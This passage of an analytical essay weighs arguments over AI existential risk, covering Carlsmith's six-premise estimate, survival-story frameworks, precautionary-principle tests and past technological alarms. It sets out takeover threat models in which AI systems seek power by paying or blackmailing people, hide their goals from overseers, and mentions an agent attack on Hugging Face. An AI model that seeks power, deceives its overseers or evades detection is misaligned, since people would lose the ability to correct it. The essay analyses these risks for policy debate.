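Cowen is also less agnostic than he claims. He says that nobody can foresee AI's effects, but he expects the good to outweigh the bad by a considerable margin, presumably because earlier technologies did more good than harm. So he too is predicting an outcome without knowing the path, from a cause he thinks he understands. He and Alexander disagree about whether AI is more like the printing press or a rival species, and appealing to uncertainty can't settle that.

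Cowen's strongest point is that destruction is easier to describe. People often invent a defence only after a danger appears, so a list of dangers drawn up in advance will usually be more complete than the list of defences. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He gave too little weight to the new varieties of wheat and rice that farmers in Asia were just starting to plant, and famine on that scale never came. An AI system trying to take over would also run into obstacles that neither it nor anyone else had foreseen. Unknown unknowns therefore can't support only one side, unless someone shows that unforeseen dangers are more likely to matter than unforeseen defences, or the reverse. Rapid capability gain would be a reason to expect the dangers to matter more, because it would leave people less time to invent defences.

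In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, and separately put the chance from unforeseen risks from human activity at about 1 in 30. He warned that any of his estimates could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction.

The separate entry for unforeseen risks is reasonable, since someone listing the dangers to humanity in 1930 would have left out nuclear war. But the entry covers every technology that people might develop in a century, so it gives no reason to stop any particular one. His figure for AI may be badly wrong, but it is his judgement about a named danger rather than an unforeseen one.

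### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated how likely power-seeking AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the risk into premises and estimated the probability of each. Each probability below assumes that the premises before it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at skills such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would let them do | 65% |
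| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of those in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
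| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith called the estimate unstable and subjective, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Fairly small changes of opinion change the product a lot. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his other figures gives 9.9%, although nothing has changed about how hard it is to make AI safe. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 60% instead gives 11.6%.

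None of the six premises is merely a claim that something unforeseen might happen. Carlsmith's fifth premise, like the chess argument, leaves open how AI systems would gain power, but he lists many possible means, including paying people, blackmailing them, developing new weapons and selling useful services. He does not think power-seeking systems are bound to succeed. He can imagine people containing and correcting failures even as the failures become more serious, and he notes that people have already held back from human cloning and from using nuclear power as much as its early promise suggested.

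### Long chains and several routes

Critics can object that an argument has too many steps for its conclusion to be credible. In a dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania, Pinker complained that people who fear AI stack up dubious assumptions, and that their deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link". Cowen quoted this on his blog, in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, and said his own view was not far from it.

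The arithmetic supports Pinker up to a point, since a chain of six links, each with a 50% chance of holding, has only a 1.6% chance of holding. But the result can also be low because the links were estimated badly. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that he had been acting like a pundit.

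Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make an outcome look too unlikely, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People often forget that each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived five stages is much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth may be 90%, not 50%. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Carlsmith discussed the problem in his report and warned that it can be hard to imagine how one's opinion of a later premise would change if the earlier ones had come true.

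One success for Trump doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since things with a 2% chance do happen. Nor does the fallacy show that long chains are usually sound. Pinker's objection is fair against anyone who describes a chain and presents its conclusion as nearly certain, but it doesn't apply to Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities himself and got 5%.

A chain also gives the probability of only one route. If three independent routes to catastrophe each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is

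1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 0.059

or 5.9%. The total may be much lower if the routes overlap. If all three depended on the same unlikely event and always happened together, it would still be 2%. Defenders who say that the routes add up, from sudden takeover to gradual disempowerment to misuse, therefore have to show that they are different routes and not one story told three ways.

### Why detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman, whose forecasters overrated the story about Poland, found the same mistake in judgements about a single person. They described Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. About 85% of the people they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

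People seem to judge how likely an event is by how well its description fits the picture in their heads. A diplomatic break between two superpowers sounds odd until an invasion of Poland explains it. If the invasion has a 4% chance and would lead to a break half the time, the whole story has a 2% chance. If there is also a 1% chance of a break happening in other ways, the total chance of a break is 3%, so the plain claim is more likely to be true than the vivid one.

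Critics such as Marcus ask defenders for a detailed route to catastrophe, but each added detail makes that route less probable. Critics are unfair if they ask for such a route and then reject the general claim because the route is unlikely.

Splitting an outcome into kinds can also raise estimates of its probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people how likely it was that a death in the United States was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. Someone asked about each item on a long list of ways AI could kill everyone may likewise give a higher total than someone asked a single question about the overall risk.

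### How would humanity survive?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse the usual question. Critics of catastrophe stories usually call them speculative, so these philosophers ask the critics to explain how humanity will survive. They describe four ways:

- scientific barriers stop AI systems from ever becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research that would make them so
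- the systems become extremely powerful but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity
- people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each of these is a layer of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of destruction is therefore the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The paper works through examples with several imaginary people.

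| Who is estimating | Barriers | Ban | Safe goals | Detection | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Fan of alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Fan of a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. For example, someone who gives barriers and bans together an 80% chance of working has to be more than 75% confident that at least one of the other two layers will work to keep the risk below 5%. Their paper also contains a small error of the kind Ord and colleagues warn about. For a person who gives each of the four layers a 5% to 25% chance of working, it puts the lowest chance of destruction at about 24%, but the correct figure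 is about 32% (0.75^4).

By "destroyed" they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count cases where AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives. Their figures cover a few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which is for catastrophe by 2070.

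Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that this approach assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways out. The approach's second premise is indeed that extremely powerful AI systems would destroy humanity. Someone who doubts this premise has to express the doubt as confidence in a survival story, even though an AI system could have the power to destroy humanity and not use it.

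The moderate optimist's row has a further problem. Someone who knows nothing about a technology might give each layer 50% out of ignorance, and would then calculate a 6.25% chance that it destroys humanity. The same reasoning would give 6.25% for the gramophone. But everyone has excellent reasons to put the gramophone's first layer close to 100%, since no improvement would make it powerful enough to threaten anyone. So the framework distinguishes AI from harmless inventions only when people fill it in with evidence.

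The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the four stories may leave out other ways to survive, such as a world with many superintelligent systems where the safe ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth story and agreed that their method gives only an upper bound on the risk. Giving the fifth story a 50% chance would cut the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. They still doubt that the overestimate is large. They argue that if you list the reasons a friend might miss your party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, it would be surprising if he missed it for some other reason.

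The comparison makes the list look more reliable than it is. Most people have been to many parties, but nobody has lived through the arrival of superintelligence. People also tend not to notice what a list leaves out. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers removed causes that accounted for nearly 40% of the failures, people should have moved that share to "all other problems", but they raised that category only from about 8% to 14%. The same habit could lead people to overlook ways to survive or die that aren't on the list.

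Even so, sceptics' answers to the survival question reveal their assumptions. The median sceptical forecaster gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but only a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe by then. Someone with those forecasts can't be relying much on scientific barriers or a ban to keep AI below human level. If they think systems at that level could threaten humanity, they must be more than 99.8% confident that the systems' goals, human oversight or something else will prevent disaster until 2100. Otherwise, they must believe that outperforming people at their jobs would not give AI the power to destroy humanity. The sceptics' other answers suggest that they hold some of each view.

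## Tests for how much mechanism is enough

Governments often have to decide how to respond to a warning before anyone has confirmed every step by which the harm would occur. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, they agreed that lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm even when they are unsure it will happen.

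Without a limit, the precautionary principle would justify alarm about anything new, because nobody has full scientific certainty about it. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, observes that scholars disagree about much of the principle but all seem to accept that it applies only to realistic threats. They have proposed several tests of whether a threat is realistic, mostly with climate change in mind.

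### Shue's three conditions

The philosopher Henry Shue thinks people should sometimes act vigorously against a disaster without knowing how probable it is. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (Shue, 2015), he requires that

- the possible losses are massive
- the losses are significantly likely, because scientists understand the mechanism well and can see the conditions for it accumulating
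- the costs of prevention are not excessive.

Shue calls the condition about likelihood the "anti-paranoia requirement". His example of paranoia, in *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, is the fear that all the oxygen on Earth might burst into flame. Nobody knows of a mechanism that could cause this. Climate change meets the requirement because physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and scientists can measure its buildup in the air. Shue adds that an unknown probability need not be small, though people tend to assume it is.

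The test depends heavily on what "well understood" means. If a coherent story is enough, Ng's alien invasion passes, because it could kill everyone, it has a mechanism, Earth's radio waves reach more stars every year, and it would cost almost nothing to stop sending deliberate messages into space. If scientists must be able to calculate when the disaster will happen, the melting of the polar ice sheets fails, because its rate and timing are still very uncertain. Shue asks for a theory of how the mechanism works and observations that its conditions are coming together, which is roughly level 3 for every link, plus an explanation of why each cause produces the next.

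The argument for AI catastrophe doesn't meet this standard. The conditions for a catastrophe seem to be accumulating as companies give AI systems more access and autonomy. But nobody understands when training would produce a lasting goal that sets a system against people, so nobody can be sure which conditions matter.

Shue's own experience shows how the test can leave out a real danger. In his earlier article he set aside the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, partly to avoid sounding alarmist, because scientists did not expect it this century. In 2014 researchers reported that the collapse had already become irreversible, though it would probably take another 200 to 300 years. Glaciologists have since disputed whether the ice has passed that point. If it has, the last chance to prevent the collapse passed before most people knew about it.

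Shue takes this as a reason to act as soon as his conditions hold. It is also a reason not to dismiss dangers that don't meet them. He presents the conditions as sufficient for action, so those dangers may still deserve a response.

### Gardiner's realistic outcomes

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher of climate ethics, starts from a rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why nobody should follow it everywhere. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6 depending on events, and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin picks the option that pays 7 or 6, because its worst result is higher. But if the better result has a 99% chance, the average payoffs are

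0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 6 = 6.99

0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 5 = 14.90

and the cautious choice gives up more than half the expected payoff to avoid a tiny loss.

Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. People must have little or no reliable information about probabilities, and they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes must be "realistic", so that only credible threats count. He calls the result the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle.

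The demand for realism excludes the fear that 5G masts damage health, which has no credible scientific basis. But people's sense of what is realistic depends on what they already believe. In the late eighteenth century, many learned Europeans dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. In 1803 the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated a shower of about 3,000 stones at L'Aigle in Normandy and convinced most of the doubters. Before then, Gardiner's test would probably have excluded an asteroid strike. A defender can reply that any test has to rely on the evidence available at the time, and that Biot's report would have changed the result.

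Hopster finds a tension between two of the conditions, because people who know nothing about an outcome's probability can't tell whether it is realistic. He concludes that the probabilities must be unclear rather than absent, and that people should multiply an estimate by their confidence in the evidence behind it. A 10% estimate that deserves 30% confidence then counts as 3%. The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson object that this makes people less cautious as their evidence gets worse. Hopster replies that people should be less cautious in that case, as long as everyone is discussing the same outcome. He thinks the intuition behind the objection comes from suspecting that something even worse might happen.

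His multiplication leaves out the chance of disaster if the evidence is wrong, which Ord and colleagues include in their formula. If that chance is 2%, the total is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 4.4%. For AI, where most of the evidence is weak, much of the estimate may come from the part he omits.

Gardiner's condition about gains also matters for AI. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer cares a great deal about gains beyond the minimum, so Gardiner's principle would not give that person a reason to be cautious even if the threat were realistic.

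### Betz's two standards for possibility

The philosopher Gregor Betz (2009), in *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises*, compared two standards for deciding which futures scientists should show to policymakers. Under modal inductivism, a future counts as possible only if people can positively infer its possibility from what they already know, as the climate scientist Judith Curry (2010) explains. Under modal falsificationism, a future counts as possible unless it conflicts with what people know. Betz thought that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had been using modal inductivism and that it was "severely flawed".

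Much of the dispute about AI comes from the choice between modal falsificationism and modal inductivism. Extinction counts as a possibility under falsificationism because nobody has shown that every route to it conflicts with what people know about AI and the world. It does not yet count as one under inductivism because nobody has shown that a complete route fits that knowledge. Marcus and Xing reason like inductivists when they ask for a demonstrated pathway, while defenders of the extinction argument reason like falsificationists when they ask critics to prove that superintelligence would be safe. The two sides could agree on the results of every experiment and still disagree about whether governments should discuss extinction.

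Both standards lead to mistakes. Modal inductivism would have ruled out the 15-megaton explosion at Castle Bravo, because its designers had calculated a yield of at most 8 megatons. Modal falsificationism would have kept that possibility open until someone checked how lithium-7 behaves in a bomb, but it would also have left open a catastrophe caused by the gramophone.

*What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (Betz, 2009) treats the lack of a firm upper limit on future warming as a reason for more drastic cuts in emissions, not as a reason to change his standard. This is more convincing for the climate than for technology in general, because extreme warming would extend a process that scientists have already measured, whereas a gramophone catastrophe wouldn't extend any known process. AI falls between these cases. Researchers have observed misgeneralised goals and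 power-seeking on a small scale, but not the lasting, large-scale versions that an AI catastrophe would require.

Betz later tried to avoid the choice. In *Varieties of Possibility* (2009) and *What's the worst case?* (2010), he proposed telling policymakers what kind of possibility each scenario is. Curry (2019), in a blog post also titled *What's the worst case?*, describes verified possibilities, which have been shown to be possible, and unverified ones, which have been stated but not shown to be either possible or impossible. The unverified ones may be the most useful for managing risk. AI extinction would be an unverified possibility. That label is accurate, but Betz admits that his scheme puts the standard rules of rational choice in doubt, so a government would still need to decide what to do about the risk.

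Some philosophers prefer to keep probabilities. *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models* argues that the objections to probabilities show at most that scientists should weigh probabilistic and possibilist approaches case by case.

In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a way to sort unverified possibilities. People who meet an argument based on such a possibility should look for others that point in different directions, then have scientists refute or sharpen as many as they can. Next, they check for symmetry, for example by asking whether refusing the technology could be just as disastrous. They judge how serious the remaining arguments are by whether the technology is novel, whether its effects would be unlimited in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems. Finally, they look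 for a decision they could defend in retrospect. Novelty counts only alongside other grounds. AI fits the criterion of unlimited effects better than the gramophone does, because copies of a system can run anywhere and keep running. But Hansson's procedure sets no threshold for when people should start to worry.

### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor would put catastrophic misalignment in a separate category of speculative risks. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, calls a risk speculative if people don't know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell them. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense. It depends on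 events that nobody can foresee, so more observation won't show whether it will happen.

They think the paperclip maximiser scenario, in which an AI destroys humanity to make more paperclips, rests on doubtful assumptions about how people use technology. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it real power. They regard a system that hides its faults as an engineering problem, since developers can look inside it and use other AI systems to check it.

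The AI Futures Project replies that the category is incoherent. Someone with complete foreknowledge would give nuclear war a probability of 0% or 100% too. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The AI Futures Project concludes that AI is harder to forecast, but only by degree.

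This objection overlooks a difference between nuclear and AI risk. Nuclear weapons exist and two have destroyed cities, so we know the mechanism works. With AI, researchers might discover that trained systems never develop lasting goals against people, which would rule out that route to catastrophe. So a speculative risk is roughly one that depends on a causal step that may not exist.

A speculative risk can still be large. If there is a 20% chance that the mechanism is real, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. That is as high as a known 5% risk, but research is more useful in the speculative case because it could show that the risk is either zero or 25%.

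The AI Futures Project also objects that setting speculative risks aside would have been disastrous with COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people pointed to the virus's rapid growth in Wuhan, while others thought predicting a pandemic required too many unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well in other countries. The AI Futures Project concedes that some alarms come to nothing, but says people who are very uncertain about safety shouldn't act as if they were certain of it.

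Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to prepare for the risk, though, by funding research, monitoring failures, protecting whistleblowers and building early-warning systems, all of which would help if their view of AI is wrong. They mainly oppose policies that would do harm if it is right, such as restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies. COVID is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show which restrictions a speculative risk can justify.

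### Harm that nobody can explain

People don't need a mechanism if they have already seen the harm. In the 1840s about 10% of the women who gave birth in one clinic of the Vienna General Hospital died of childbed fever, compared with about 4% in another. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor there, noticed that the students who worked in the deadlier clinic also dissected corpses. In 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and by 1848 the death rate in both clinics was about 1.3%. He suspected that particles from the corpses were to blame, but he couldn't say what they were or how they killed. Many doctors rejected his advice, and women continued to die in hospitals that could have followed it.

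Lenz's warning about thalidomide was similar, and the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, long before anyone could explain the damage. Regulators who insist on knowing the cause can do great harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, whose danger regulators often disregarded because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease.

Observed harm can also mislead people. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield linked the MMR vaccine to autism on the basis of 12 children. A later Danish study of more than 500,000 children found that autism was no more common among vaccinated children. Semmelweis and Lenz compared exposed people with unexposed people, while Wakefield had only a list of cases.

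Some of the harm AI has already done justifies a response even without a theory of why it happened. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a regulator could require companies to isolate their hacking tests properly, whatever the agents' motives were. But nobody can compare a world that AI has destroyed with one that it has not, so an argument from the attack to extinction has to describe how one could lead to the other.

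### Matching the response to the detail

The tests so far treat "enough" as a single threshold, but possible responses to a warning differ greatly in cost. Hopster follows the philosopher Daniel Steel in holding that precautions should be proportional to how plausible and severe the threat is. Suppose either a monitoring system costing £1 billion or a ban costing £200 billion would prevent a loss of £1,000 billion. The monitoring is worth its price if the chance of the loss is above 0.1% (1 / 1,000), while the ban is worth its price only if the chance is above 20% (200 / 1,000).

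When nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe, the level of detail in a warning is a rough guide to how large a burden the warning can justify. The table shows one way to match the two.

| Response | What the warning needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Level 1, a named source of danger | Researchers need somewhere to look, and little is lost if they find nothing |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Level 2, a described process | Inspectors need to know which signs to watch for |
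| Limits on particular uses | Level 3 for the links that the limit would break | People lose some benefits, so the fault should be more than a story |
| A general ban | Level 3 for every link up to the point where people could no longer reverse course | Everyone loses the benefits, including people who reasonably doubt the danger |

A ban requires evidence only for the links up to the point of no return, because evidence about later links would arrive too late to use. Defenders would have to show that systems develop lasting goals against people and that they gather and keep power to pursue them, but not how an AI system would find and kill the last survivors. Those links are still at level 2, so on this scale the evidence supports research, monitoring and some limits, but not yet a general ban.

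Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to require more justification for a ban. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Funding research into AI risks doesn't restrict anyone's freedom in that way, but requiring a licence to build a model does.

Some defenders will answer that extinction is so bad that costs hardly matter. If people value avoiding it at a million times the £1,000 billion in the example, the ban becomes worthwhile once the probability of extinction exceeds 0.00002%. With a threshold that low, almost any alarm would justify a ban, including many about harmless inventions. Hopster accepts that worse disasters should require less evidence, but only after the threat has passed a minimum standard of plausibility. Without that standard, anyone could justify a ban by imagining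 a bigger disaster.

### When waiting takes too long

The strongest objection to this scale is that people may not have time to reach its higher levels. Shue thinks it is irresponsible to call only for more research once his conditions hold, because delay can make a preventable danger unpreventable. The AI Futures Project likewise points to antibiotic resistance, which earlier generations could have slowed by prescribing fewer antibiotics.

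Suppose that researchers need E months to collect the evidence for a ban, governments need B months to pass and enforce it, and a system that people can't control is T months away. Waiting for evidence is safe only if

E + B < T

If E is 12 and B is 24, people have time to wait when T is 48 but not when it is 30. Nobody knows T, and rapid capability gain would make it shorter than most people expect. A system that hid its goals would make E longer.

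If this objection is applied without limit, it leads back to the novelty alarm, because anyone who fears an invention can say that the proof will come too late. Defenders need a reason to think that AI in particular would give little warning. They offer rapid gain and hidden goals, but both are still at level 2, so the case for banning AI before the evidence is in depends on some of the least certain links in the chain.

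Governments can reduce B without waiting for E by deciding now which test results would trigger a pause, training the inspectors and negotiating the terms with other countries. If that cut B from 24 months to 6, waiting would be safe with T at 30, since 12 + 6 = 18. These preparations are far less burdensome than a ban, but some carry the danger that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because a government that can halt every large AI project can also decide who is allowed to have one. Inspectors and incident reports would be useful even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, but a permanent licensing system might leave a few companies in control of it.

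## Six other technological alarms compared with AI

Scientists and governments have had to respond to warnings of global disaster before, often with less evidence than they wanted. The six earlier warnings compared here differed in how detailed they were and how they turned out. They are not a random sample, so they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often such alarms come true.

### Igniting the atmosphere

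The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. In this scenario, the explosion would heat the surrounding air until nitrogen nuclei fused, and the energy released would heat the next layer of air, spreading the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports the view, usually attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton, that it would be better to live under the Nazis than to take this risk.

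Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report in August 1946. The reaction can only spread if newly heated air gains more energy from fusion than it loses, mainly as radiation that escapes through the transparent air. They therefore calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

If the factor stays above 1, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed, for example, that nuclei fused whenever they touched and that every fusion released as much energy as the most plausible reaction could. The factor still never fell below about 1.6, and it got that low only at around 100 billion degrees, which would have taken far bigger bombs than anyone was then planning.

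The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, suspects that few people who tell this story have read the report to the end. It concludes that the reaction is unlikely to spread, but mentions a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and calls further work highly desirable. The report came a year after the first test, and Wellerstein can't tell whether the physicists had used exactly the same reasoning beforehand. In October 1945 Teller wrote that the risk had been greater before the test, because their conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

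In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled out a spreading explosion in the air or the oceans. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with 20 times its actual amount of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen.

The alarm was at level 4 by 1946, and the calculation was evidence against it. The method was safer than the one used for Castle Bravo, whose designers made their best estimate of the yield and overlooked a reaction. Konopinski and his colleagues overstated the reactions they knew about, so they could have missed a small one without changing the answer.

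### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, smashes protons together in a tunnel near Geneva. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would make tiny black holes that would settle inside the Earth and consume it. Two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the project, without success. Their fear required four things to be true:

1. Space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances, so that the collider has enough energy to make black holes.
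2. The black holes do not evaporate.
3. Some of them move slowly enough for the Earth to trap them.
4. They grow fast enough to do harm before the Sun dies.

Nobody has found evidence for the first link, and physicists had strong reasons to reject the second. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes lose energy, and ones this small should vanish in about 10^−27 seconds. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined what would happen if Hawking was wrong.

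Whether a trapped black hole would be dangerous depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to matter in the lifetime of the solar system. If it is more, the black hole might grow quickly enough to be dangerous. But cosmic rays, natural particles from space, would make the same black holes when they hit white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are so dense that the black holes would stop inside and consume them. Astronomers can see such stars that are more than a billion years old, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The black holes are therefore safe at every possible distance, and both arguments apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

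As in the ignition calculation, Giddings and Mangano chose the worst case whenever they were uncertain. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars.

They also examined a simpler argument, that for billions of years cosmic rays have hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC's collisions, and the Earth is still here. This argument works for black holes with an electric charge, which the Earth would stop. Neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would move so fast that they might pass through the Earth, but the collider might make a few slow ones.

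A reader of Wellerstein's blog raised another problem with this argument. Only people whose planet survived can look back at its history, so they would all see a safe record even if most planets had been destroyed. The evidence from dense stars largely avoids this problem, because people could have lived on Earth and found that all the old white dwarfs had disappeared.

The first link in this alarm never got beyond level 2, but Giddings and Mangano could calculate the last link well enough to place it at level 4. They didn't have to find out whether extra dimensions exist, because the last link fails either way. But their result applied only to the energies they had considered. When physicists proposed a 100 TeV collider, with about seven times the energy of the LHC, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the safety analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production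 at future 100 TeV collider* and excluded stable charged black holes.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), explained why this made them dangerous. Since nothing near the ground destroys them, they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that protects living things from much of that light:

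Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the cycle. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to lecture notes from Columbia University.

The CFC alarm was close to level 3 from the start. Chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory, and James Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. It wasn't at level 4, because nobody could calculate the damage reliably. In four reports between 1976 and 1984, the American National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at 7%, then about 16%, then 5% to 9%, then 2% to 4%. A loss of a few percent would also have been hard to see, because ozone naturally varies far more than that by season and latitude. Rowland (2006) plots this variation at four places between Leningrad and southern Australia.

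The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software had flagged them as possible errors.

The reactions Molina and Rowland had described could not explain such a loss. In the dark Antarctic winter, clouds of ice and nitric acid form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, harmless chlorine compounds turn into a form that sunlight splits in spring. The freed chlorine atoms then destroy ozone through a different cycle, which, unlike the second reaction above, doesn't need free oxygen atoms. Chemists worked out most of this after they saw the hole. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply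 where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, rose.

Governments agreed in September 1987 to limit CFCs, as Rowland recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987). The World Meteorological Organization expects the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

The CFC warning is the best example for people who think a warning can be right without correctly explaining how the harm will happen. Molina and Rowland identified the cause, but the worst damage happened in a different place, by a different route, and was much greater than anyone had predicted. The unforeseen route still began with CFCs, so limiting them blocked both routes. Somebody who had warned in 1974 only that new chemicals might have unknown effects would not have told governments which chemical to limit.

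People were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if industry had happened to use bromine compounds instead, a catastrophic ozone hole would have existed everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before anyone knew how to look for it.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

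In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such machines could live on natural materials and outcompete real bacteria, they could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People called this outcome grey goo.

Drexler illustrated the speed with a machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so one machine would double 36 times and become

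2^36 ≈ 69 billion

The machines would weigh more than the Earth in less than two days, although he added that they would run out of chemicals long before then.

The warning about tiny self-copying machines was level 2. Bacteria prove that something tiny can copy itself from materials around it, but nobody had built a machine that could, let alone one that could eat everything. The machines' doubling is simple arithmetic, but the danger depends on what they could use as food and energy.

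By 2004 Drexler was much less worried. According to University of Toronto Magazine, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in a paper that year that natural chemicals are too varied for replicators to feed on all of them, since a dandelion and a lion are made of very different things. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wrote that machines that don't copy themselves would manufacture things more simply and efficiently. He complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered public debate and distracted people from more serious issues.

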